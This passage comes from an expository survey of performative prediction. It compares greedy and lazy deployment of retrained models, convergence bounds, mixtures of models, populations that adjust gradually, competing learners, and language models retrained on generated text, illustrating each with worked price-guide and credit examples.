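average of ‖∇ℓ(z; φ)‖² over D(θ) ≤ σ² + K²‖φ − G(θ)‖²

for some constants σ and K. The gradient on a single record may be noisy, and its size may grow as the model moves away from the best fit, but only at a limited rate. In the price guide example, the gradient is φ − z. Its average square is the variance of prices plus the squared gap between φ and the average price, so the condition holds with σ equal to the standard deviation and K equal to 1.

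Greedy deploy, which releases a new model after every record, then has an expected squared distance from the stable model of at most

M / [(γ − εβ)²k + 8K²]

after k updates. M is either 2σ² or 8K² times the initial squared distance, whichever is larger. The number of entries in a record has disappeared from the formula, although σ² usually grows with the number of parameters.

This guarantee is weaker because it limits an average instead of holding with high probability in every round. An expected squared distance of 0.01 still allows up to a 4 percent chance that the model is more than 0.5 away.

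The theorem's bound is also loose. In the price guide example with ε = 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a starting guide of 10, the stable guide is 20. The theorem guarantees an expected squared distance of 0.01 from the stable guide after about 320,000 prices, but an exact calculation with the same step sizes shows that about 3,400 are enough.

### Releasing every update or saving them up

Lazy deploy updates the model many times between releases. In the version Mendler-Dünner and colleagues analysed, the number of records the bank collects before its next release grows in proportion to kᵅ, where k is the number of deployments so far and the bank chooses α. A navigation service could release a revised travel-time estimate after every trip, or collect trips for several days before releasing one.

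In the table, δ is the target for the expected squared distance, so δ = 0.01 means a typical distance of 0.1. (In the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, δ is the distance itself.) The table's numbers omit constants.

| | Records needed | Deployments needed | Records if δ = 0.01 and α = 2 | Deployments if δ = 0.01 and α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1/δ | 1/δ | 100 | 100 |
| Lazy | (1/δ)^((α+1)/α) | (1/δ)^(1/α) | 1,000 | 10 |

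With α = 2, the expected squared distance under lazy deploy falls roughly as 1/k², reaching 0.01 at the tenth deployment. By then the bank has collected 1 + 4 + 9 + ... + 100 = 385 records. The table gives 1,000 because it uses the sum's growth rate, k³, instead of the exact total. In the full proof, both exponents for lazy deploy are slightly larger, by a factor that approaches 1 as the first batch grows.

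Lazy deploy therefore uses ten times as many records but only a tenth as many deployments. If a bank had to wait a year after each deployment to see who defaults, it would finish in 10 years with lazy deploy instead of 100.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey gives the number of lazy deployments as 1/δ^α. With these values that would be 10,000, far more than greedy deploy needs, so it must be a misprint of the original 1/δ^(1/α).

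In the formulas, a larger α reduces both numbers, to about 316 records and 3 deployments at α = 4. But the formulas describe what happens as δ approaches zero, and they omit a minimum number of deployments that matters at ordinary accuracies. Lazy deploy imitates RRM, and in the price example it cannot converge in fewer rounds than RRM. Reducing the distance from 10 to 0.1 takes RRM 7 rounds at ε = 0.5 and 44 at ε = 0.9, however much data the bank collects in each round.

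### Which one wins?

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared the two methods on the price problem, using a standard deviation of 0.1. Both methods started from a guide of 10 and used the step sizes from the theorems. In the main comparison, lazy deploy used α = 1, so it collected one more price before each release than it had before the previous one.

Greedy deploy did better when ε was small, and lazy deploy did better when ε was close to the threshold of 1. Further runs of 50,000 updates at ε = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 used different values of α. Lazy deploy made faster early progress with a small α, but a larger α gave better long-run results with fewer deployments.

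They published these results as graphs, but the problem is simple enough to calculate the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the stable guide after 50,000 prices:

| ε | Stable guide | Distance under greedy deploy | Distance under lazy deploy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.013 |

Greedy deploy releases 50,000 models in this time, while lazy deploy releases only about 315. At ε = 0.2, greedy deploy is still about seven times as accurate as lazy deploy.

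At ε = 0.9, almost all of greedy deploy's error is left over from its starting guide, which was 90 too low. Sampling noise alone would leave it only about 0.004 from the stable guide. The theorem's step sizes are very small at this ε, and the first update moves the guide only about 1 percent of the way toward the sampled price. A better starting guide or larger steps could therefore reverse the result. Lazy deploy is less sensitive to the starting guide because the steps it takes between deployments do not have to shrink as ε grows.

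These rates do not include the burden on people of adapting to each new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention this burden as a reason to deploy less often, but they do not measure it. Lazy deploy is the less burdensome method if the main effort is learning how each new model works, but it may be the more burdensome one if the main effort is changing one's features, since it collects data from more people who have changed theirs.

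### How much better could another algorithm do?

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's explanation of why gradient steps converge on shifting data also applies to many other algorithms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several methods whose known convergence rates carry over to shifting data. They include accelerated methods, which use momentum from earlier steps, and clipped gradient methods, which limit how far one extreme record can move the model. They also include proximal point methods, which refit the model but penalize large moves, and inexact methods, which solve each step only approximately. A bank can therefore choose an algorithm that suits its data without a new theory.

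Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, in *Stochastic approximation with decision-dependent distributions*, worked out how accurate such a procedure can eventually be. Their bank draws one record per deployment, lets its steps shrink more slowly than 1/t, and reports the average of all the models it has deployed. After many rounds, the error of this average is approximately normal, with covariance

W⁻¹ΣW⁻ᵀ / t

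Σ describes the noise in single-record gradients at the stable model. W describes how fast the average gradient changes as the model moves away from the stable one, and it combines the curvature of the loss on fixed data with the effect of the shift in the data.

In the price example, the curvature is 1 and the shift contributes −ε, so W is 1 − ε. With a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the error is 1/[(1 − ε)²t]. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 therefore takes 100 prices if sellers don't react, 400 if ε is 0.5, and 10,000 if ε is 0.9. A reaction in the opposite direction reduces the number needed. If sellers lowered their prices by 0.5 for every increase of 1 in the guide, W would be 1.5 and about 44 prices would be enough.

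With several parameters, the error can be much larger in some directions than in others. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, each of two parameters shifts the data for the other, with ρ = 0.9. The typical error along (1, 1), where the reaction reinforces the model, is 19 times that along (1, −1), where the reaction opposes it.

Cutler and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of many records, no procedure for finding the stable model can do better than this average. They compared procedures on the problem and slightly altered versions of it, to exclude one that happens to guess the right answer to a single problem. So in the long run, lazy deploy cannot need fewer records than one-record updates do, but it can still need fewer deployments, which the result does not cover.

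### Reusing data from earlier deployments

A bank that keeps its old records can also refit on data from several deployments at once. Khorsandi and colleagues tested this on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, using full refits rather than gradient steps. In their simulation, rejected applicants get new values for their changeable features, drawn at random from the original population.

The experiments measured loss shift, the change in each model's loss between the data before its deployment and the data after it. Loss shift falls to zero as the model becomes stable. Averaging the last two batches of data nearly halved it compared with using only the latest batch. The improvement was greatest in the early rounds, and some remained after 50 rounds. Averaging more batches reduced loss shift further, but each additional batch helped less. Computing time per round and memory use grow in proportion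 to the number of batches.

The price example suggests that old data help when refits overshoot. If the average price is 10 − 0.9θ, the guide swings from one side of its stable value to the other. Averaging two batches dampens the swings, so the guide's distance from the stable value falls to 1 percent of its initial size after 12 rounds instead of 44. If the average price is 10 + 0.9θ, the guide approaches the stable value from one side, and old data slow it down, so the same accuracy takes 66 rounds instead of 44.

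Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that averaging two batches can let retraining converge on more problems. They used a variant of the theory that measures reactions to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Under some further conditions, the ratio that replaces ρ can be as high as about 1.155 instead of 1. The improvement does not apply to the condition ε < γ/β. When ε is exactly 1 in the price example, no stable guide exists, so no combination of old data can find one.

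### What simulated people cost to compute

With real applicants, the bank has to wait for responses after each deployment. Simulating a deployment avoids the wait, but the computer must then work out a response for everyone in the sample.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the classifier. With a linear classifier and the squared-distance costs used so far, the gradient response and the exact response both have simple formulas, so calculating either takes very little computation.

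For a neural network, the computer has to search for each person's response. In the 2026 experiments of Geary and colleagues, this search took 1,000 steps per batch. Each step passes the whole batch through the network to compute how the score changes with the features. Ordinary training needs one such pass per update, so simulating responses this way takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. The researchers went through the data up to 50 times during training and recomputed the responses for each new version of the model. Because the networks were small, they thought most laptops could have run the experiments.

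Including the part of the gradient that REGD omits requires more computation. For each person, the computer has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per feature and one for each of the two multipliers, or 12 unknowns for 10 features. A network of the size they used has about 18,000 parameters when there are 10 features, but the computer can solve just one system per person, for the combination of unknowns that affects the loss, and use that solution for all the parameters.

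Geary and colleagues approximate the system's solution with a truncated Neumann series, which replaces division with a sum of products. For ordinary numbers, the full series is 1/(1 − a) = 1 + a + a² + ..., and the computer stops after a few terms. With a = 0.5, the first three terms give 1.75, while the exact value is 2.

A graph in an appendix to their 2026 paper shows validation accuracy against running time for REGD with each response and for the total gradient, on some of the datasets, using a single graphics card. The appendix gives no running times as numbers and does not discuss the graph, so the paper does not establish how much extra time the total gradient takes for a given gain in accuracy.

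A bank could avoid much of this work by applying lazy deploy inside the simulation, making several updates on the altered features before computing everyone's responses again. With 10 updates for each round of responses, the thousandfold overhead would fall to about a hundredfold, although the later updates in each round would use responses to a slightly outdated model.

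## What becomes of the method when its assumptions are relaxed?

The convergence results for REGD apply to a single model with a curved loss, used on a population that reacts weakly and forgets earlier models. Few deployed systems fit that description. Researchers have mostly dropped these assumptions one at a time, but in exchange have had to add another assumption or accept a weaker kind of stability.

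### Measuring reactions by predictions

A neural network breaks the assumption that the loss is convex in its parameters. Swapping two of its internal units changes the parameters but not the predictions, and a network halfway between the two versions usually predicts worse than either. The loss therefore has several separate low points, although squared error is still convex in the prediction.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, used this by treating the population as a function of the model's predictions. Two networks count as close if they predict similar values, however different their parameters are. Their version of sensitivity is

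χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f′ − f‖²

where ‖f′ − f‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions over the base population. The χ² divergence on the left takes the squared change in the probability of each kind of record, divides it by the old probability, and adds up the results. A kind of record that grows from 10 to 12 percent of the population contributes 0.004, while one that grows from 0.1 to 2.1 percent contributes 0.4. A kind that did not exist before makes the divergence infinite. The original credit simulation moved a fixed list of people to feature values that nobody had before, so it fails this condition however weak the reaction is.

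The theorem uses three more numbers. The curvature γ and the steepest slope M now describe how the loss changes with the prediction. C limits how much smaller the squared gap between two models' predictions can be on an induced population than on the base population. Each full refit then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

√(Cε) M/γ

and retraining converges when this is below 1.

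The earth mover's distance would not work here. In a counterexample from Mofakhami and colleagues, the model multiplies a single feature by a/ε, where a is between 1 and 3, and deploying it moves everyone's feature to εa. The best prediction is always 3.75, so retraining replaces a with 3.75/a. Starting from 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5. A smaller ε makes people move less, but the model multiplies their features by more, so the cycle remains.

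The theorem also requires that averaging two allowed models' predictions give the predictions of another allowed model, a condition that networks of a fixed size generally do not satisfy. Mofakhami and colleagues omitted this condition in the conference proceedings and later corrected the theorem. The corrected version gives a weaker guarantee for networks. Suppose the loss is squared error and, for any induced population, some network can match the ideal predictor to within an error κ. Then, if 2√(Cε) M/γ is below 1, retraining comes within a multiple of κ of the stable predictor.

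A simulation illustrates the theorem with loan applicants who, as in the experiment of Khorsandi and colleagues, get random new values for their changeable features after a rejection. The predicted risk lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and the chance of rejection is the predicted risk plus δ. The ratio above is then (1 − δ)/δ, so the guarantee for networks needs a δ above two thirds. Every applicant then has at least a 67 percent chance of rejection whatever the model predicts. The reaction is weak in this example because the model has little effect on who gets rejected. The theorem places the network within about 5κ of the stable predictor when δ is 0.9, and within about 45κ when δ is 0.7.

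In their experiment on the Give Me Some Credit data, a network with six hidden units converged at both of these values, as the theorem predicts. They think the stable network relies less on the changeable features because resampling breaks the link between those features and default.

The theorem assumes that every refit finds the best possible network for the current data, which no practical training method can guarantee. It also does not cover REGD, which takes single gradient steps.

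### Accepting a small gradient in place of a best fit

In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai analysed greedy deploy, the form of REGD that releases a new model after each record or small batch, when the loss is non-convex. Since a full refit may then have several equally good answers, they replaced the stable model with a weaker goal, a δ-stationary model. A model is δ-stationary if the squared length of its average gradient, measured on the data it induces, is at most δ.

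At δ = 0, no small change to the model would reduce the loss on current data to first order. A very different model might still fit those data much better, and a bank that refitted from scratch might find it. This cannot happen when the loss is strongly convex, and the definition then reduces to ordinary stability.

The proof requires a smooth loss but no curvature. It also needs a limit on how much the loss can change when the data shift, which Li and Wai obtain in two ways. In the first, the loss changes at a limited rate as a record changes, and sensitivity is measured by the earth mover's distance. In the second, the loss has fixed upper and lower limits, and sensitivity is measured by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. Let B be the resulting limit on how much a shift in the data can raise the loss per unit change in the deployed model.

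Each gradient step tends to lower the loss on the current data, and deploying the new model can then raise it by up to B times the length of the step. Sampling noise keeps the steps long even where the average gradient is small. Below some gradient length, the proof can no longer show that progress outweighs the possible rise. If the noise has a constant standard deviation σ, the expected squared gradient of a model picked at random from a long run is at most about

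4B(σ + B)

Li and Wai call this remainder the bias. With B = 0.1 and σ = 1, the bias is 0.44. Averaging 100 records per step cuts σ to 0.1 and the bias to 0.08, and using the whole population reduces the bias to 0.04. In ordinary training, small enough steps remove the effect of this kind of noise, but here the bound does not shrink with the step size.

Lazy deploy also reduces the part of the bound that comes from noise. As the number of private steps between releases grows, the limit approaches 16B², or 0.16 in the example.

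The theorem sets no maximum on ε, but its bound grows with the square of the reaction's strength. When the reaction is strong enough, the bound no longer rules out any gradient the loss could have.

Li and Wai tested greedy deploy on 800 artificial records with a non-convex loss. The squared gradient fell quickly, then levelled off at a higher value when people reacted more strongly. That fits the theorem, but their fixed step size would cause some fluctuation even in ordinary training, so bias may not explain the whole plateau. In a second test, spammers changed their emails by following the slope of the score from a spam filter with 3,421 parameters. Raising the cost parameter from 0 to 100 made little difference to the result. Li and Wai suspected that this was due to how they had simulated the spammers. The filter's score may have been nearly flat at most emails, so that following its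 slope hardly changed them.

### Adjusting the penalty to the reaction

In *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025) kept the problem convex and obtained curved decision boundaries by using a support vector machine with a kernel. A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between two groups. The kernel lets it work as if each record had many extra features computed from the original ones. For example, if one group lies inside a circle and the other outside, no straight line separates them, but a cut-off on the extra feature x₁² + x₂² does.

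The classifier minimizes ½‖θ‖² plus w times the average hinge loss. The hinge loss is zero for records on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and otherwise rises in proportion to the shortfall. The first term supplies a curvature of 1. Zhong and colleagues add a constant entry to each record so that this term also penalizes the intercept, which would otherwise leave a gap in the curvature.

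They measure the population's reaction by its effect on the classifier's errors. Records inside the margin pull the next refit toward themselves, and the new ε is the maximum change in their average pull, in the direction that matters for the refit, per unit change in the deployed model. A refit then multiplies distances between models by at most εw. The bank chooses w, so it can lower w until εw is below 1, or below ½ when it has only samples. Their algorithm estimates ε from the latest deployments, sets w to 0.49 divided by that estimate, and refits.

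This ε is hard to estimate because its definition involves the refitted models, which change with w. A bank that lowers w in response to ε therefore changes ε as well. An estimate from a few deployments can also miss a stronger reaction to other models. If w becomes very small, the penalty dominates and the data hardly affect the classifier.

The required samples are far smaller than in the original theorem for REGD. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and an error whose standard deviation is 1, about 1,600 records per round give a success probability above 99.99 percent in each round, compared with the 100 billion records mentioned earlier. However, the proof applies the central limit theorem as if the direction of the pull were fixed in advance. That direction depends on the same sample, so more records may be needed.

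On artificial data shaped like two circles, the method was 98.2 percent accurate when people shifted their features, compared with 96.1 to 97.4 percent for retrained neural networks. Zhong and colleagues also simulated 440 Taiwanese companies, half of them bankrupt, that adjusted their finances in response to a bankruptcy forecast. Some bankrupt companies became solvent as a result. The method's accuracy fell from 87.7 to 81.3 percent as the companies reacted more strongly, while that of the best competing method fell from 80.4 to 74.4 percent.

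The evidence for stability is weaker. Stability was measured by the cosine of the angle between successive models' parameters, which is 1 if their direction does not change. On the bankruptcy data, the average cosine after 20 rounds was 0.79 for the weakest reaction and 0.51 for the strongest. A cosine of 0.51 is an angle of about 59 degrees, so the classifier was still changing substantially. Random changes in the companies' outcomes may explain this. The neural networks' cosines were close to zero, but the cosine is a poor measure of their stability, because networks with quite different parameters can make the same predictions.

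### Choosing at random among several models

Sometimes no single stable model exists. In the earlier example, the school helps pupils whose predicted chance of failure is at least ½, and pupils pass only if they get this help.

Farina and Perdomo let the school choose at random from a list of models. They score this mixture by averaging each model's loss on the data it induces, and call the mixture stable if no single model has a loss below that average on the combined data. Suppose the school predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.49 the other half. Everyone fails in the first case and passes in the second, so the average loss is about 0.255. The best single prediction for the combined data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so the mixture is nearly stable. A mixture of 0 and 1 has an average loss of 1, so it is far from stable.

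Farina and Perdomo find such mixtures with no-regret algorithms. Whatever data arrive, the average loss of such an algorithm eventually exceeds that of the best single model in hindsight by only a negligible amount. The algorithm fixes each model before the next record arrives, so on average the loss on that record equals the model's expected loss. Low regret on the sampled records therefore implies that an equal mixture of all the deployed models is nearly stable. The proof doesn't involve comparing the populations that two models induce, so it needs no assumptions about the distribution map, not even continuity. The loss must still be bounded.

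Greedy deploy has no regret if the loss is convex and the step sizes shrink suitably. After T deployments, the mixture's expected loss is within

1.5GR/√T

of the best single model's, where G is the largest possible gradient and R is the greatest distance between two allowed models. If both are 1, then 10,000 deployments bring the difference down to 0.015. For strongly convex losses the difference shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. Ordinary squared and logistic loss, which are not strongly convex on every record, reach a similar rate with a more elaborate algorithm.

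Refitting also works if the school uses all its past data rather than only the latest batch. If its first prediction is 0, the next ones are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and they approach ½. But whenever the prediction is below ½, the school denies help to the whole cohort, and in the long run about half of the cohorts fail. If the school predicted ½ every year, everyone would pass and the squared loss would be the same. A stable mixture can therefore be a poor policy even when its loss is as low as possible.

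Mixing also doesn't help when the guide price keeps rising. If the publisher caps the price, gradient steps raise it to the cap, and the mixture then consists almost entirely of that maximum.

Farina and Perdomo argue that mixtures are practical, and give the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cut-off for extra help. A school could draw a model for each pupil, who would then respond to that model's prediction. This seems reasonable when people react after the prediction is made. It fits strategic applicants less well, since they change their features before the bank scores them and would not know which model to prepare for. They would respond to the mixture as a whole, whereas the guarantee assumes that each model is evaluated on the population it would induce if deployed alone. The bank could instead draw one model for everyone and wait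 for people to adapt, but it would then have to keep redeploying. Either way, two people with the same features may get different decisions.

### When part of the outcome does not depend on the model

A different description of the population allows a single model to settle under strong reactions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. After the platform deploys predictions h, the average watch time of video x is

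αf*(x) + βh(x)

Here f* is a stable signal, such as the quality of the video, which does not depend on the model. The numbers α and β measure the influence of quality and of the platform's own prediction. The platform refits by least squares with a penalty δ on the squared size of its predictions, which gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to α/(1 + δ − β) times f*. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge for any β.

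Suppose α is 1, β is 3 and δ is 6, and two videos have qualities of 8 and 4. The predictions settle at 2 and 1 minutes, which ranks the videos correctly. But people watch for 14 and 7 minutes, so the predictions are far too low. The penalized price guide in an earlier example had the same defect.

The correct ranking depends on β being the same for every video. If prominence increases watch time more for some videos than for others, the prediction for each video converges to αf*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). With α = 1 and δ = 6, a video with quality 8 and β = 1 gets a prediction of 1.33, while a video with quality 6 and β = 3 gets 1.5. Retraining still converges, but it ranks the worse video first.

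If the platform needs only the ranking, it can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each refit. Hardt proved that the predictions then approach the direction of f* for every positive α and nonnegative β, unless they start in the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and f* by at most β/(α + β). When the platform's influence is nine times that of quality, an initial angle of 90 degrees falls to about 1 degree within 44 rounds.

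Two refits may be enough to calculate the stable point without further refitting. In the original price example, the guide moves from 10 to 15 and then to 17.5. The second move is half the first, so the publisher can infer that β is 0.5 and calculate the stable guide of 20 directly. This calculation doesn't require the refits to converge, but it does require accurate averages and a constant β. When β exceeds 1, the answer is useless. If sellers overreact by a factor of 1.5, the calculation gives a stable guide of −20, and on the video platform the unpenalized stable point would rank the worst videos first.

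Hardt's results hold however the mix of features changes, as long as no kind of record disappears or appears for the first time. Such changes don't affect full refits because the model is flexible enough to fit the average outcome for each kind of record separately. For linear models with squared loss, Hardt also proved that greedy deploy converges when β is below 1 + δ, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the features always keep some variation in every direction. This proof covers REGD itself and allows a strong reaction, but it requires the average outcome to follow the assumed formula.

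### Populations that remember earlier models

The distribution map assumes that people have finished reacting before the next round. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced it with a rule of gradual adjustment:

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

In each round, a share α of the population takes on D(θ), the distribution that the current model θ would eventually produce, and the rest stays as it was. If the bank stops changing its model, the population approaches D(θ). Under the memory option in the credit simulator, by contrast, applicants kept moving forever.

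Suppose α is 0.2 in the price example, and the publisher sets each new guide to the latest average price. If that average is p, the next one is 0.8p + 0.2(10 + 0.5p), or 0.9p + 2. The guide still converges to 20, but each round removes only a tenth of the remaining distance. The publisher can also hold each guide for ten rounds, which lets sellers adjust more fully before the next refit.

| How prices respond | Refits to cover 99 percent of the distance | Rounds |
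|---|---|---|
| At once | 7 | 7 |
| Gradually, refit every round | 44 | 44 |
| Gradually, refit every ten rounds | 8 | 80 |

Slow adjustment can also help. When sellers lowered their prices by 2 for every increase of 1 in the guide, full refits overshot by more each round. With α = 0.2, each round reduces the guide's distance from its stable value of 3⅓ to 40 percent of what it was, so the guide settles there. Slow adjustment does not help if sellers raise prices by 1.5 for every increase of 1 in the guide, because the guide still moves away from its stable value, only more slowly.

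Gradual responses cause more difficulty for methods that look for the optimum, because these methods have to estimate how the data respond. Suppose the shop whose demand is 10 − 2θ at price θ raises its price from 1 to 2. If only a fifth of the response appears in the next round, demand falls by 0.4 instead of 2. If the shop treated this as the full response, it would settle on a price of about 4.2, when the best price is 2.5. Izzo, Zou and Ying addressed gradual reactions in a 2022 follow-up to their performative gradient descent. In the shop example, the shop also has to learn that 80 percent of demand carries over from each round to the next. It can then divide the immediate fall of 0.4 by the remaining 0.2 to get the long-run fall of 2.

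Farina and Perdomo also drop the rule of gradual adjustment and let the data depend on past models in any way. A no-regret algorithm then produces a stable sequence, meaning that no single fixed model would have done better on average over the data that arrived. The data may still never settle. The comparison also doesn't account for the quite different data that a fixed model might have led to.

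### Several models acting on one population

Navigation apps share the same roads, and lenders often score the same applicants. Narang and colleagues (2023) studied learners whose data depend on everyone's models. Retraining converges, as Farina and Perdomo summarize the result, if

√(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ... + ρₙ²) < 1

where ρᵢ is the ratio εβ/γ for learner i, with sensitivity measured against changes in all the models together.

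Suppose several publishers issue price guides, and the average price is 10 plus 0.3 times the sum of all the guides. Each publisher sets its next guide to the average price. With one publisher, the guide settles at about 14.3. With three, each guide settles at 100. With four, guides that start at 10 rise to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep rising, even though each publisher's procedure would settle if it were the only one. The condition predicts this exactly, because its left side is 0.3 times the number of publishers.

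Adding learners does not always increase their total influence. If the guides split a fixed readership, each would have less effect as their number grew, and four guides could be as stable as one.

Failure can also be less regular than steady growth. Piliouras and Yu, in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2023), found that systems of several learners can pass from stability to chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting models eventually lead to completely different paths. Nobody can then predict the models far ahead, even though nothing in the system is random.

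Farina and Perdomo's mixtures do not need the joint condition. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, an equal mixture of all the rounds is nearly stable for each learner, regardless of how many learners there are. But to deploy that mixture, competitors would have to jointly pick a round at random and all return to the models they used in it. The result is therefore more useful for describing how the learners did on average than for deciding what any of them should release.

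### Language models trained on their own text

A language model predicts the next word from the preceding text. As more of the text available for training comes from earlier models, each new version learns partly from its predecessors. Hardt treats human text as the stable signal in this loop. Let P* be the probabilities of the next word in human text and Pₜ those of the current model, and let λ be the share of generated text in the next training set. If the new model reproduces its training data exactly, then

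Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

With 90 percent generated text, each round still removes a tenth of the difference from human text, so 44 rounds remove 99 percent.

The share of human text can shrink over time and the difference will still go to zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. This happens if the share is ½ in the first round, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on. If it is ¼, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the shares fall too quickly, and half of the initial difference remains forever.

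Keeping all old data makes the process much slower, because each new batch is a smaller part of the collection. If every round adds fixed amounts of human and generated text, the difference falls roughly as t^(−s), where t is the number of rounds and s is the human share of what each round adds. Removing 99 percent of the difference takes on the order of 10,000 rounds when s is ½, and on the order of 10²⁰ when s is 0.1, which is too many to be practical.

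These results are mathematical, and Hardt did not test them on a language model. They also leave out sampling error, which matters most when human text is scarce. According to the formula, a model trained only on its own output (λ = 1) never changes. But if a word makes up 0.1 percent of a model's output, a 1,000-word sample has about a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A model that reproduces such a sample exactly will never use the word again, and neither will its successors unless new human text reintroduces it.

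Human text may not stay independent of the models either. If people begin to write more like the systems they use, P* also changes, and fresh human text can no longer be used to recover the original signal.
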